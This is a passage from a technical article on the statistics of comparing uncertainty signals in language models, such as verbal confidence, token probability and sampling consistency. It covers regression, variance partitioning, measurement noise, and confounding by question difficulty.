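The predictions are the same as before, but *v′* and *t* are uncorrelated, so dropping one doesn't change the weight of the other. The weight of *v′* is 0.10 with or without *t*. The weight of *t* is now 0.45, its plain correlation with correctness. The variances of the two terms also add, so the joint R² is 0.10² × 0.75 + 0.45² = 0.0075 + 0.2025 = 0.21.

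The theorem is easy to misapply. Getting the correct weight requires residualising the signal, but residualising the outcome is optional. Removing token probability only from correctness, then regressing the result on raw verbal confidence, gives a slope of 0.075 instead of 0.10.

*The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (Ding, 2020) shows that residualising only the signal gives the right weight but the wrong standard error. The errors in that regression still contain everything that token probability could have explained. In our example, their variance is 0.99 instead of 0.79, which makes the standard error about 12% too large. If we residualise both the signal and the outcome, the errors match those of the full regression, and the usual standard error needs only a small correction for the number of signals removed. The basic forms of two more robust standard errors are then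 identical to those of the full regression. One allows for errors whose spread varies, as happens when the outcome is right or wrong. The other allows for clustered data, such as several answers to the same question. The paper traces the theorem back to a 1907 paper by Yule.

### Unique and shared R²

Regressions are nested when one contains all the signals of the other and at least one more. With two signals, three regressions are enough to split the explained variance:

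| Signals in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.0900 |
| Token probability | 0.2025 |
| Both | 0.2100 |

Adding verbal confidence to token probability raises R² from 0.2025 to 0.21, so its unique variance is 0.0075. Adding token probability to verbal confidence raises it from 0.09 to 0.21, so the unique variance of token probability is 0.12. The remainder is the shared variance:

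$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_v + R^2_t - R^2_{vt} = 0.09 + 0.2025 - 0.21 = 0.0825$$

*Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012) explains that a predictor's unique variance is the square of its semipartial correlation. For verbal confidence, that is 0.087², or about 0.0075. Verbal confidence explains 9% of the variance in correctness by itself, but token probability also explains more than nine tenths of that 9%.

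This 0.0825 is a share of the variance in *correctness*, not the squared correlation between the two signals, which is 0.25.

A unique part of 0.0075 is small enough that it could be chance. The standard test compares the gain in R² with the variance that remains unexplained:

$$F = \frac{(R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_t)/1}{(1-R^2_{\text{both}})/(n-3)}$$

The 1 is the number of signals added, and the 3 is the number of fitted coefficients, which are the two weights and the constant. With 1,000 answers, *F* is 9.5, well above the threshold of about 3.9 for significance at the 5% level. With 200 answers, it is only 1.9. A unique part of this size would reach the threshold at roughly 400 answers. A significant result rules out only chance in the choice of answers. It does not rule out noise in the measurement of token probability, which can also leave verbal confidence with some unique variance.

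### When the shared part is negative

If the correlation with correctness is instead 0.10 for verbal confidence and 0.50 for token probability, and the two signals still correlate at 0.50 with each other, the product $r_{yt}r_{vt}$ is 0.25. This is more than 0.10, so the numerator is negative. The semipartial correlation of verbal confidence is −0.17 and its partial correlation is −0.20.

| | First example | Second example |
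|---|---|---|
| Weight of verbal confidence | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Weight of token probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Joint R² | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Unique to verbal confidence | 0.0075 | 0.03 |
| Unique to token probability | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Shared | 0.0825 | −0.02 |

Verbal confidence explains 1% of the variance on its own, but adding it to token probability explains another 3%. The two unique parts add up to 0.30, which is more than the joint R² of 0.28, so the shared part is −0.02. The shared part can be negative because it is a difference between R² values, not an amount of variance. A negative value means that the two signals explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately.

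Suppression is the name for this. It's easiest to understand in an extreme case. Suppose token probability depends on two unrelated things, how well the model knows the answer and how common the answer's wording is:

$$t = 0.866\,k + 0.50\,w$$

Only knowledge (*k*) bears on correctness, and it correlates with correctness at 0.577. Token probability (*t*) then correlates with correctness at 0.50 and has an R² of 0.25. Suppose also that verbal confidence (*v*) depends only on wording (*w*), so *v* = *w*. It is then uncorrelated with correctness, and a researcher who chose signals by their individual correlations would discard it. But *t* − 0.50*v* equals 0.866*k*, which has an R² of 0.33. Adding verbal confidence raises R² by a third because the regression can use it to subtract the effect of wording from token probability.

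Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, show when the weaker of two signals gets a negative weight. If both signals correlate positively with the outcome, this happens when the correlation between the signals is greater than the ratio of the smaller outcome correlation to the larger. In the first example the ratio is 0.30/0.45 = 0.67, which is above the 0.50 correlation between the signals, so the signals are merely redundant. In the second it is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, which is below the correlation between the signals, so the weaker signal's weight is negative. Nickerson and Brown call this "negative suppression" and reserve "classical suppression" for a signal whose own correlation with the outcome is zero.

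They also show that negative suppression is Simpson's paradox when all three variables have only two values. In their example, a less invasive operation for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. However, open surgery succeeded more often for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Surgeons had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. The difference between the operations changes sign once we account for stone size, just as the correlation between verbal confidence and correctness in our second example goes from positive to negative once we account for token probability.

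Checking only whether the shared part is negative can miss a reversed sign. If verbal confidence has a correlation of 0.10 with correctness and token probability has one of 0.50, the weight of verbal confidence turns negative once the two signals correlate above 0.20, but the shared part doesn't turn negative until they correlate above about 0.38. Unique variance can't reveal the reversal either, because squaring removes the sign, so a report should always give the sign of the semipartial correlation next to it. Without the sign, a unique part of 0.03 could mean that stated confidence is extra evidence that an answer is right or, as here, that among answers with the same token probability, the more confidently stated ones are more often wrong.

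### Three signals and seven parts

Commonality analysis extends this split to any number of signals. Three signals give seven parts: one unique to each signal, one shared by each pair, and one common to all three. Nathans and colleagues note that *p* signals give 2*ᵖ* − 1 parts, so an analysis with one signal of each of the five kinds would have 31.

To see how it works, we add sampling consistency (*c*) to the first example. Let it correlate at 0.50 with correctness, 0.80 with token probability and 0.50 with verbal confidence. We then run a regression for every combination of signals:

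| Signals | R² |
|---|---|
| *v* | 0.0900 |
| *t* | 0.2025 |
| *c* | 0.2500 |
| *v*, *t* | 0.2100 |
| *v*, *c* | 0.2533 |
| *t*, *c* | 0.2569 |
| *v*, *t*, *c* | 0.2588 |

Each part is a sum and difference of these values:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Only *v* | R²(*vtc*) − R²(*tc*) | 0.0018 |
| Only *t* | R²(*vtc*) − R²(*vc*) | 0.0054 |
| Only *c* | R²(*vtc*) − R²(*vt*) | 0.0488 |
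| *v* and *t*, not *c* | R²(*vc*) + R²(*tc*) − R²(*c*) − R²(*vtc*) | 0.0015 |
| *v* and *c*, not *t* | R²(*vt*) + R²(*tc*) − R²(*t*) − R²(*vtc*) | 0.0057 |
| *t* and *c*, not *v* | R²(*vt*) + R²(*vc*) − R²(*v*) − R²(*vtc*) | 0.1146 |
| All three | R²(*vtc*) minus the six parts above | 0.0810 |

Adding sampling consistency to the regression splits each of the earlier parts in two. Token probability had a unique part of 0.12 when verbal confidence was the only other signal. Sampling consistency also explains 0.1146 of that, which leaves 0.0054 unique. The unique part of verbal confidence falls from 0.0075 to 0.0018 for the same reason. A statement such as "token probability uniquely explains 12%" is therefore incomplete without a list of the other signals in the regression.

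Token probability may still be worth keeping, even though its unique part is now half a percent. It takes much less compute than sampling consistency, and if we drop sampling consistency instead, R² only falls from 0.26 to 0.21. The largest parts in the table are shared, and we keep a shared part as long as we keep one of the signals that share it.

The three unique parts can't be negative, because adding a signal to a least-squares regression never lowers its R². Any of the four shared parts can be negative because of suppression, and small estimates can also fall below zero by chance. A bootstrap helps to tell suppression from chance. It draws a new set of answers at random from the old set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes all the parts. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each part gives its interval. If the data include several answers to each question, the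 bootstrap should draw whole questions. *Emotion and expertise*, a study of how listeners judge emotion in music, reported such intervals for its parts. Musical mode had a unique part of 0.32 in ratings of how positive the music sounded, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.43.

### Dividing the shared parts

Many readers would prefer one number per signal to seven or 31 parts. Those numbers depend on the rule used to assign the shared variance among the signals. For example, if we enter the signals one at a time, verbal confidence raises R² by 0.09 when it enters before token probability and by 0.0075 when it enters after.

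Shapley averaging, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, takes the mean over all possible orders of entry. With only verbal confidence and token probability, that gives

$$\frac{0.09 + 0.0075}{2} = 0.049 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.2025 + 0.12}{2} = 0.161$$

which add up to the joint R² of 0.21. The same numbers come from giving each signal its unique part and half of the shared part. In general, the method divides every shared part equally among the signals that share it. For the three-signal example, the results are 0.032 for verbal confidence, 0.090 for token probability and 0.136 for sampling consistency.

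Dominance analysis, which the psychologist David Budescu introduced in 1993, produces the same averages, called general dominance weights. It also includes two stricter comparisons. One signal completely dominates another if it adds more R² to every possible set of the remaining signals, including the empty set. It conditionally dominates if it adds more on average at each set size. In our example, sampling consistency completely dominates token probability because it has the higher R² alone (0.25 against 0.20) and adds more when verbal confidence is already in the model (0.16 against 0.12). Complete dominance is more robust than a higher average because it doesn't depend on how the comparisons are weighted.

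The equal division is a convention, and it can make one signal's share depend on how many near-copies of another are included. This matters for uncertainty signals because many of them are near-copies of one another. Suppose we enter token probability twice under two names. The joint R² stays at 0.21, but verbal confidence's Shapley share falls from 0.049 to 0.035 because it now gets a third of the shared part instead of half. The two copies of token probability get 0.0875 each, and each has a unique part of zero. It's better to put closely related signals into one block, such as all the scores computed from the same samples, and add or remove the whole block.

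Averaging also hides suppression. In the second two-signal example, the Shapley share of verbal confidence is (0.01 + 0.03)/2 = 0.02, which looks like a weak but ordinary contribution. *Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* (2012) gives an example with three predictors and a joint R² of 0.301. One predictor has zero correlation with the outcome and a general dominance weight of 0.016, which ranks it as the least important. Commonality analysis gives it a unique part of 0.034 and two negative shared parts, −0.030 and −0.010. The negative parts show that the predictor works by suppression and which other predictors it makes more predictive.

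### Outcomes that are right or wrong

The calculations so far treat correctness as 1 or 0 and fit straight lines to it. That is acceptable as a description, but a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by passing the weighted sum through the same squeezing function that a linear probe uses. It doesn't minimise squared error, so it has no R² in the usual sense. The most common substitute is McFadden's R².

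It uses the log-likelihood, the sum over all answers of the logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to what actually happened. If the regression gave a right answer a 0.8 chance of being right, that answer contributes ln 0.8. McFadden's R² compares the log-likelihood with that of a regression without any signals, which gives every answer the overall success rate:

$$R^2_{\text{McF}} = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{null}}}$$

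In the earlier example of ten answers, the signal was high for five answers, four of them right, and low for the other five, two of them right. The log-likelihood is −6.73 without the signal and −5.87 with it, so McFadden's R² is 0.13. The ordinary R² was 0.17. The two measures use different scales, so a unique part measured with one shouldn't be compared with a unique part measured with the other.

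The method of nested regressions carries over directly. Here are invented results for 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right:

| Signals in the logistic regression | Log-likelihood | McFadden's R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | −673.0 | 0 |
| Verbal confidence | −639.4 | 0.050 |
| Token probability | −592.2 | 0.120 |
| Both | −588.9 | 0.125 |

The unique part of the explained variance is 0.005 for verbal confidence and 0.075 for token probability, and the shared part is 0.045. To test the unique part of verbal confidence, we add it to a model that already includes token probability, which raises the log-likelihood from −592.2 to −588.9. Twice that rise is 6.6, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one added signal, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

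Dominance analysis also works for logistic regression. *Using Dominance Analysis to Determine Predictor Importance in Logistic Regression* (Azen and Traxel, 2009) gives criteria for a suitable substitute for R², and *Exploring predictors' importance in binomial logistic regressions* (Soares, 2025) is a tutorial that includes a bootstrap.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, however, applies to least squares and not to logistic regression. If we residualise verbal confidence on token probability and enter the residual alone in a logistic regression, its weight generally differs from the weight of verbal confidence in the full regression. If we keep token probability in the regression with the residual, the two weights are equal, because the two regressions then make identical predictions.

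Most work on uncertainty signals reports AUROC, which can also be computed for a residual. For verbal confidence, this means predicting it from token probability, keeping the residual, and checking how often the residual is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. In the first example, suppose that 60% of answers are right and that both signals follow bell curves with the same spreads and the same correlation among right answers as among wrong ones. Replacing each signal with its residual then lowers the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.55 for verbal confidence and from 0.77 to 0.70 for token probability. In the second example, the AUROC for verbal confidence falls from 0.56 to 0.40. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the residual tends to rank wrong answers higher, so it is another way to spot a reversed sign.

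A residual's AUROC can overstate the improvement that users would get from a combined score. In the first example, the residual's AUROC is 0.55, which is 0.05 above chance, but adding verbal confidence to token probability raises the AUROC only from 0.766 to 0.772. The gain is smaller because most pairs of answers differ enough in token probability that a little extra information doesn't change their order.

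### Which question each quantity answers

These quantities can look like competing measures of how important a signal is, but they answer different questions. For verbal confidence in the first example:

| Quantity | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with correctness | 0.30 | How well does it track correctness if we have no other signal? |
| Regression weight | 0.10 | Between answers with equal token probability, how much does the prediction change per standard deviation of verbal confidence? |
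| Unique variance | 0.0075 | How much explained variance do we lose by dropping it? |
| Partial correlation | 0.097 | How well does it track the variation in correctness that token probability leaves unexplained? |
| Shared variance | 0.0825 | How much explained variance survives if we drop either signal, but not both? |
| Shapley share | 0.049 | How much does it add on average over all orders of entry? |
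| AUROC of the residual | 0.55 | How often is a right answer's residual higher than a wrong answer's? |

(The question for shared variance makes sense only when the value is positive.)

Some methodologists object to splitting variance this way. The psychologist David A. Kenny argues that it generally makes no scientific sense to speak of the variance due to a given predictor, because such measures depend on the order of entry and on how the predictors correlate. He also argues that unique variance has little use in interpretation. He is right about the phrase "due to", since the shared 0.0825 can't be assigned to verbal confidence or to token probability, and no calculation can divide it correctly between them. But unique variance is useful for deciding whether to keep asking a model for its confidence when the token probabilities are already available, because it measures how much explained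 variance would be lost by stopping, for the signals and dataset at hand.

None of these quantities shows causation. *Linear Model and Extensions* points out that the common reading of a regression weight, as the effect of one signal while "holding the other constant", rests on a theorem that is pure algebra and doesn't involve actually holding anything constant. Nobody fixed the token probabilities and then varied the stated confidence.

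The shared variance of 0.0825 would be the same if the model computed its stated confidence from its token probabilities, or if both depended on how familiar the subject was. Similarly, when the outcome is whether the model later withholds its answer, stated confidence might have a large unique part because the model reads its own stated number and acts on it, or because some internal state produces both the number and the decision. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to intervene, for example by changing the stated number in the conversation and checking whether this affects how often the model withholds its answer.

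## Checking that a unique part is not an artefact of noise or scale

A signal can have unique variance even if it measures exactly the same thing as another signal. Suppose a model has one internal quantity, such as how well it knows the answer, that correlates at 0.60 with correctness. Two signals each equal this quantity plus random noise. The noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, and its variance equals that of the quantity itself. Half of each signal's variance is then noise, so each has a reliability of 0.5. (Reliability is the share of a signal's variance that recurs in a repeated measurement of the same thing.)

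The noise lowers each signal's correlation with correctness from 0.60 to 0.60 × √0.5 = 0.42, for an R² of 0.18. The signals correlate with each other at 0.50. For two equally good signals, the joint R² is

$$R^2_{\text{both}} = \frac{2\times 0.18}{1+0.50} = 0.24$$

Adding either signal to the other raises R² by 0.06, so each has a unique part of 0.06 and the shared part is 0.12. With only 100 answers, the *F* test from the previous section gives 7.7, above the threshold of about 3.9. The gain is real, but it comes from averaging two noisy readings, which cancels some of their noise.

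| Reliability of each signal | R² of one signal | Joint R² | Unique to each | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| 0.80 | 0.288 | 0.320 | 0.032 | 0.256 |
| 0.95 | 0.342 | 0.351 | 0.009 | 0.333 |

Even at a reliability of 0.95, the unique part is larger than the 0.0075 for verbal confidence in the first example of the previous section. Unique variance alone therefore doesn't show that a signal has distinct content.

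The most direct check is to measure the old signal again, for example by drawing ten more samples. If that raises R² as much as adding verbal confidence does, the gain from verbal confidence is not evidence that it contains anything new.

### How often noise produces a false finding

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem of controlling for a noisy measure with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days for which the analyst has only people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, instead of temperature records. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the ratings left a partial correlation of 0.33, while controlling for the true temperature left −0.02. The spurious partial correlation appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeated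 simulations. A study that controls for token probability runs the same risk if token probability is a noisy measure of the model's evidence for its answer.

A larger sample makes this worse, because the leftover association really exists between the measured variables and a test detects it more reliably with more data. With 3,000 observations and correlations of 0.3, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 16% of the time at a reliability of 0.8 and 48% of the time at 0.4. The false positive rate usually peaked at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy signals correlate too weakly with anything to reach significance, while controlling for a precise signal leaves little of the shared association.

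Westfall and Yarkoni also examined the argument that two measures must be distinct if each adds to the other. They calculated how often two measures of a single quantity would both be significant when that quantity correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. With a reliability of 0.8, this happens more than 65% of the time at a sample size of 300, and more often in larger samples. Many studies of language models use thousands of answers, so two significant unique parts are weak evidence that the signals measure different things.

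### Estimating reliability

To estimate a signal's reliability, we decide which differences count as noise, then measure the signal twice and correlate the results. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which repeats the same prompt with the same settings, from parallel-forms reliability, which rewords the prompt. It recommends retesting even at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness, because rounding in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change the output.

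For verbal confidence, the two kinds of repeat can give very different results. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 27B rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions once while answering and again when shown the same answers later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, which is the reliability estimate. Its square, 0.40, instead measures how well one noisy rating predicts the other.

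In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) changed the response format instead. They asked five Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five verbal labels, and to choose between answering and passing when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The number correlated at 0.13 with the label and at −0.07 with the choice, and the label correlated at 0.25 with the choice, all below the minimum of 0.60 they had set. The correlations are low partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little room for variation. The choice to pass may also measure something other than confidence, so these correlations probably underestimate reliability.

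Sampling consistency needs no extra questions. We can split ten samples into two sets of five, compute the signal from each set and correlate the results. Each half is noisier than the full set, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation *r* between halves into the reliability of all ten samples:

$$\alpha = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.60 between halves gives a reliability of 0.75. To estimate a probe's reliability, one can fit it twice on separate sets of marked answers and compare the two sets of scores on new answers.

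### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise lowers correlations, an effect called attenuation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{\alpha_1\,\alpha_2}}$$

For the two noisy copies, the corrected correlation is 0.50/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1, as expected for two measures of one quantity. A corrected correlation clearly below 1 suggests that the signals differ in more than noise.

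The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities we assume. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 between verbal confidence and token probability. If token probability has a reliability of 0.90 and verbal confidence has Gemma's 0.63, the corrected value is 0.18. If we instead set the reliability of verbal confidence to 0.13, the correlation Ghosh and colleagues found between numbers and labels, the corrected value is about 0.40. These figures come from different models, so neither corrected value is an estimate for any one model.

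*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that the correction assumes independent errors, is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for rank correlations, and makes the estimate more uncertain when reliabilities are low. Two scores computed from the same ten samples violate the independence assumption. Their shared errors raise the observed correlation, so the corrected correlation is too high.

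Low reliabilities can inflate the corrected correlation because the formula divides by them. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied the correction to two scores for training images, separately within each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible for a true correlation. The paper's remedy is to correct only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then to divide by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller.

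The interval around the corrected figure should reflect the uncertainty in the reliabilities. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) does this with a bootstrap on synthetic data in which the true effect is 1.0. The uncorrected interval ran from 0.79 to 0.96 and missed the true value. The corrected one ran from 0.92 to 1.11.

### Latent-variable models

A latent-variable model includes noise in the regression by treating each recorded number as an unobserved quantity plus error. It then estimates how the unobserved quantities relate to each other and to the outcome. With at least two readings of each signal, it can estimate the amount of error from the data.

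Westfall and Yarkoni reanalysed 604 adults' answers to two personality questionnaires that have three traits in common. In ordinary regressions, both measures of the same trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting behaviour, but in the latent-variable models they almost never did.

These models need more data. Westfall and Yarkoni found that when the two signals overlap heavily, detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 200 observations if the control signal has no noise. It takes 400 if the control signal's reliability is 0.8 and 2,300 if it is 0.4.

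If there is only one reading of each signal, it's still possible to ask how much noise would remove the finding. In the previous section's first example, the numerator of verbal confidence's partial correlation was 0.30 − 0.45 × 0.50. Allowing for noise in token probability changes it to

$$0.30 - \frac{0.45\times 0.50}{\alpha_t}$$

This reaches zero when the reliability of token probability, $\alpha_t$, is 0.75, so the unique part of verbal confidence is credible only if we have good reason to think token probability is more reliable than that. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the full analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities.

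### Testing a second outcome

Noise can't easily explain two signals that predict different things. If two signals are noisy copies of one quantity, noise reduces each signal's correlations with all outcomes by the same factor. The ratio of one signal's correlations with two outcomes must then equal the other's:

$$\frac{r_{v,\text{correct}}}{r_{v,\text{keep}}} = \frac{r_{t,\text{correct}}}{r_{t,\text{keep}}}$$

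Suppose token probability correlates at 0.40 with correctness and at 0.30 with whether the model keeps its answer. A noisier copy of token probability might correlate at 0.20 and 0.15. If verbal confidence instead correlates at 0.20 and 0.40, it can't be such a copy, however noisy.

Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probability predicts linearly, then tested how well the residual predicted two outcomes. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.64 for whether the model kept or withheld an answer, but 0.49 for whether the answer was correct. If token probability were just a noisy measure of the evidence, the residual would still contain some of that evidence, which should push both figures above 0.5. Noise in token probability is therefore a poor explanation for this result.

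Noise in verbal confidence is harder to rule out. If the model withholds an answer whenever the noisy internal quantity behind its stated confidence falls below a threshold, the noise affects the decision and so helps predict it. The equal-ratio test fails in that case too, because it assumes the noise is unrelated to both outcomes. One safeguard is to take the confidence from one wording of the prompt and the decision from another, so that fewer quirks of a single wording affect both.

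### Curves and ceilings

Linear residualisation removes only the straight-line relation between two signals. Suppose token probability *t* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and verbal confidence and the chance of a right answer are both exactly *t*². Verbal confidence then contains no information that token probability lacks, and the two signals have the same ranking and AUROC. But a linear regression of correctness on token probability has an R² of 0.375, and adding verbal confidence raises it to 0.40, an apparent unique part of 0.025 that arises only because the relation between the signals is curved.

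A plot of the residual against the control signal shows whether the regression missed a curved relationship, because the points then form a bend instead of a level band. To remove the curve, we can add squared terms or a flexible curve to the regression, or compare only answers with nearly equal token probability. We can also repeat the analysis with log-probabilities and with ranks, since the scale of the control signal can affect even AUROC by changing how the residual ranks the answers.

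When a signal hits its ceiling, many answers tie at the top value and its relation to other signals flattens there. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, token log-probability explained less than 1% of the variance in verbal confidence, but verbal confidence varied very little. A saturated signal is also a poor control, because it can't account for differences among answers that all have a stated confidence of 100. Every other signal will then seem to have a large unique part. Researchers can address this by using a response format that spreads the reports out, or by setting a rule in advance for excluding the signal. Ghosh and colleagues required at least three distinct values, which excluded the base model's verbal labels from all six of its datasets.

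### Comparing one number with thousands

A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, while token-probability confidence is a single number. A regression can use the extra dimensions to fit chance patterns. For example, if a regression on 3,000 answers has an R² of 0.10, adding 1,000 columns of random numbers would raise R² by about 0.30.

Cross-validation deals with this by fitting the regression on some answers and measuring R² on others. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used five such splits to compare hidden states with six summaries of the token log-probabilities as predictors of verbal confidence. Its ridge regression, which penalises large weights, applied the same penalty to every set of predictors. One penalty rarely suits both a regression with six columns and one with several thousand. A penalty too weak for the joint regression lets it overfit, which can hide a real gain,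 while one too strong for the smaller regression makes it predict worse, which exaggerates the gain. It's safer to choose the penalty separately for each set of signals, using only the training answers.

Any choice or rescaling of dimensions must also be based only on the training answers. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) shows that using the whole dataset to pick the highest-variance columns can badly bias the validation error, even though the selection never uses the outcome. Results also vary with how the answers are split, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) points out for models of brain activity, so several random splits are better than one.

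On new answers, adding a useless signal can lower R². *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* sets such negative gains to zero. If the true gain is zero and chance errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, this raises the average estimate to 0.004. The paper's peak gain of 0.38 is far too large to come from this bias, but a series of small positive gains with no negative ones would be suspicious. Reporting negative gains unchanged avoids the bias, and all gains can then be compared with those obtained after shuffling the added signal among answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) similarly corrects another measure that is biased upwards by subtracting the average from 2,000 shuffles.

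### Rows that are not independent

Answers to the same question are often correlated, so five of them provide less evidence than five independent answers would. If the relevant values correlate at 0.60 within a question, 5,000 rows from 1,000 questions carry about as much information as 5,000/(1 + 4 × 0.60) ≈ 1,470 independent rows. Standard errors that assume independent rows are then far too small. All answers to a question should go into the same cross-validation fold, since otherwise a probe can do well by recognising questions from its training data. Any residualisation should also be refitted in each bootstrap resample, as Kumaran does with 1,000 resamples.

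Combining datasets can create a large correlation between two signals. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between verbal confidence and a probe's score across all their test answers. After they calibrated each signal separately for each model on each dataset, the correlation rose to 0.83. Calibration had moved both signals towards the model's accuracy on each dataset, so most of the new correlation reflected which combinations of model and dataset were easy. This is another reason to compute correlations separately for each combination.

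Errors in the correctness labels can also depend on the model. Cacioli found that an automatic marker missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it didn't recognise them inside longer sentences. After correction, the model whose token probabilities had seemed most informative about correctness fell from first to third of four. Random marking errors weaken every signal, but errors that depend on answer length can give unique variance to any signal that tracks length.

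### Checklist

1. Take two readings of each signal and record what changed between them.
2. Check whether a second reading of the old signal adds as much as the new signal does.
3. Work out how unreliable the control signal would have to be for the unique part to disappear.
4. Repeat the analysis with curves, ranks and log-probabilities.
5. Check each signal for ceilings and ties.
6. Keep all answers to a question in one fold, and do all scaling, selection and fitting on the training folds.
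7. Report negative gains, alongside the gains from a shuffled signal.
8. Have a person mark a sample of short and long answers from each model.
9. Before claiming that two signals measure different things, test them on a second outcome.

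## Controlling for question difficulty and answer length

Two signals can agree, and both can predict correctness, even if neither contains information about the particular answer, because both can reflect how hard the question is. An obscure question tends to lower the token probability of whatever the model answers, make its sampled answers vary more and reduce its stated confidence. It also makes a wrong answer more likely.

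Suppose the ease of a question correlates at 0.60 with each of two signals and at 0.50 with correctness, and that the signals have nothing else in common. The signals then correlate at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 with each other and at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 with correctness. Like the noisy copies in the previous section, each signal seems to have a unique part (about 0.04), but neither would add anything to a regression that already included ease.

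Researchers cannot measure a question's difficulty directly, so they use proxies such as its wording, human ratings, or other models' success rates. The choice of proxy can change the conclusion.

### How closely the signals follow difficulty

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, took 500 problems from each of two mathematics sets, HARP and E2H-AMC, and gave them to eight models. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven that got it wrong. Leaving out the model under study keeps its own errors from entering both sides of the correlation. These are the average Spearman correlations with difficulty:

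| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC | Both sets, only problems the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among answers to seven rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Length of the solution | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Stated numerical uncertainty fell in between, at 0.39 on HARP and 0.29 on E2H-AMC. On HARP, difficulty alone would make semantic entropy and stated uncertainty correlate at roughly 0.51 × 0.39 = 0.20.

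The last column shows that a model's samples disagree more on problems that other models miss, even when the model's own answer is right. This variation is a nuisance when predicting whether that one answer is correct, because it gives some right answers low scores, but it may be useful when predicting how often the model would succeed over many attempts.

The success rate of a few models is a noisy measure of difficulty. Bao and colleagues divided their eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and correlated the two groups' difficulty rankings. The median correlation was 0.46 on HARP and 0.82 on E2H-AMC. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the eight-model measure has a reliability of about 0.63 on HARP and 0.90 on E2H-AMC. Controlling for the HARP measure would leave much of the effect of difficulty in place, so the signals would seem to share something more than difficulty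 even if they did not.

### The delegation game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on their own uncertainty, without asking them to report it. Each model first took a baseline test, which recorded whether its answers were right and, where the provider returned token probabilities, the entropy over the answer options. The model then played a game with a fictional teammate, whose results on 50 other questions it was shown. For each new question, it could answer or delegate to the teammate, aiming to get as many right answers for the team as possible.

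The analysis correlated the decision to answer or delegate with the baseline result, after removing the effect of cues that could make a question look hard:

- the subject and human-rated difficulty of science questions, or the topic and answer type of factual ones
- the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters
- for models with token probabilities, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

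Many models delegated more often on questions they had got wrong in the baseline test, but the partial correlation between getting a question wrong and delegating it never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. When entropy replaced correctness, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which means entropy accounts for about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in that model's decisions that the cues leave unexplained. Entropy probably does better because a single right or wrong answer is a crude measure of uncertainty that counts a lucky guess as knowledge.

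The surface cues often correlated with the decisions at least as strongly as entropy or correctness did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those questions.

Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. In most comparisons, these reports followed the surface cues more closely, and baseline entropy less closely, than the game decisions did. A study of verbal confidence could therefore underestimate how much information a model can act on.

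### Twenty models with a shared idea of what is hard

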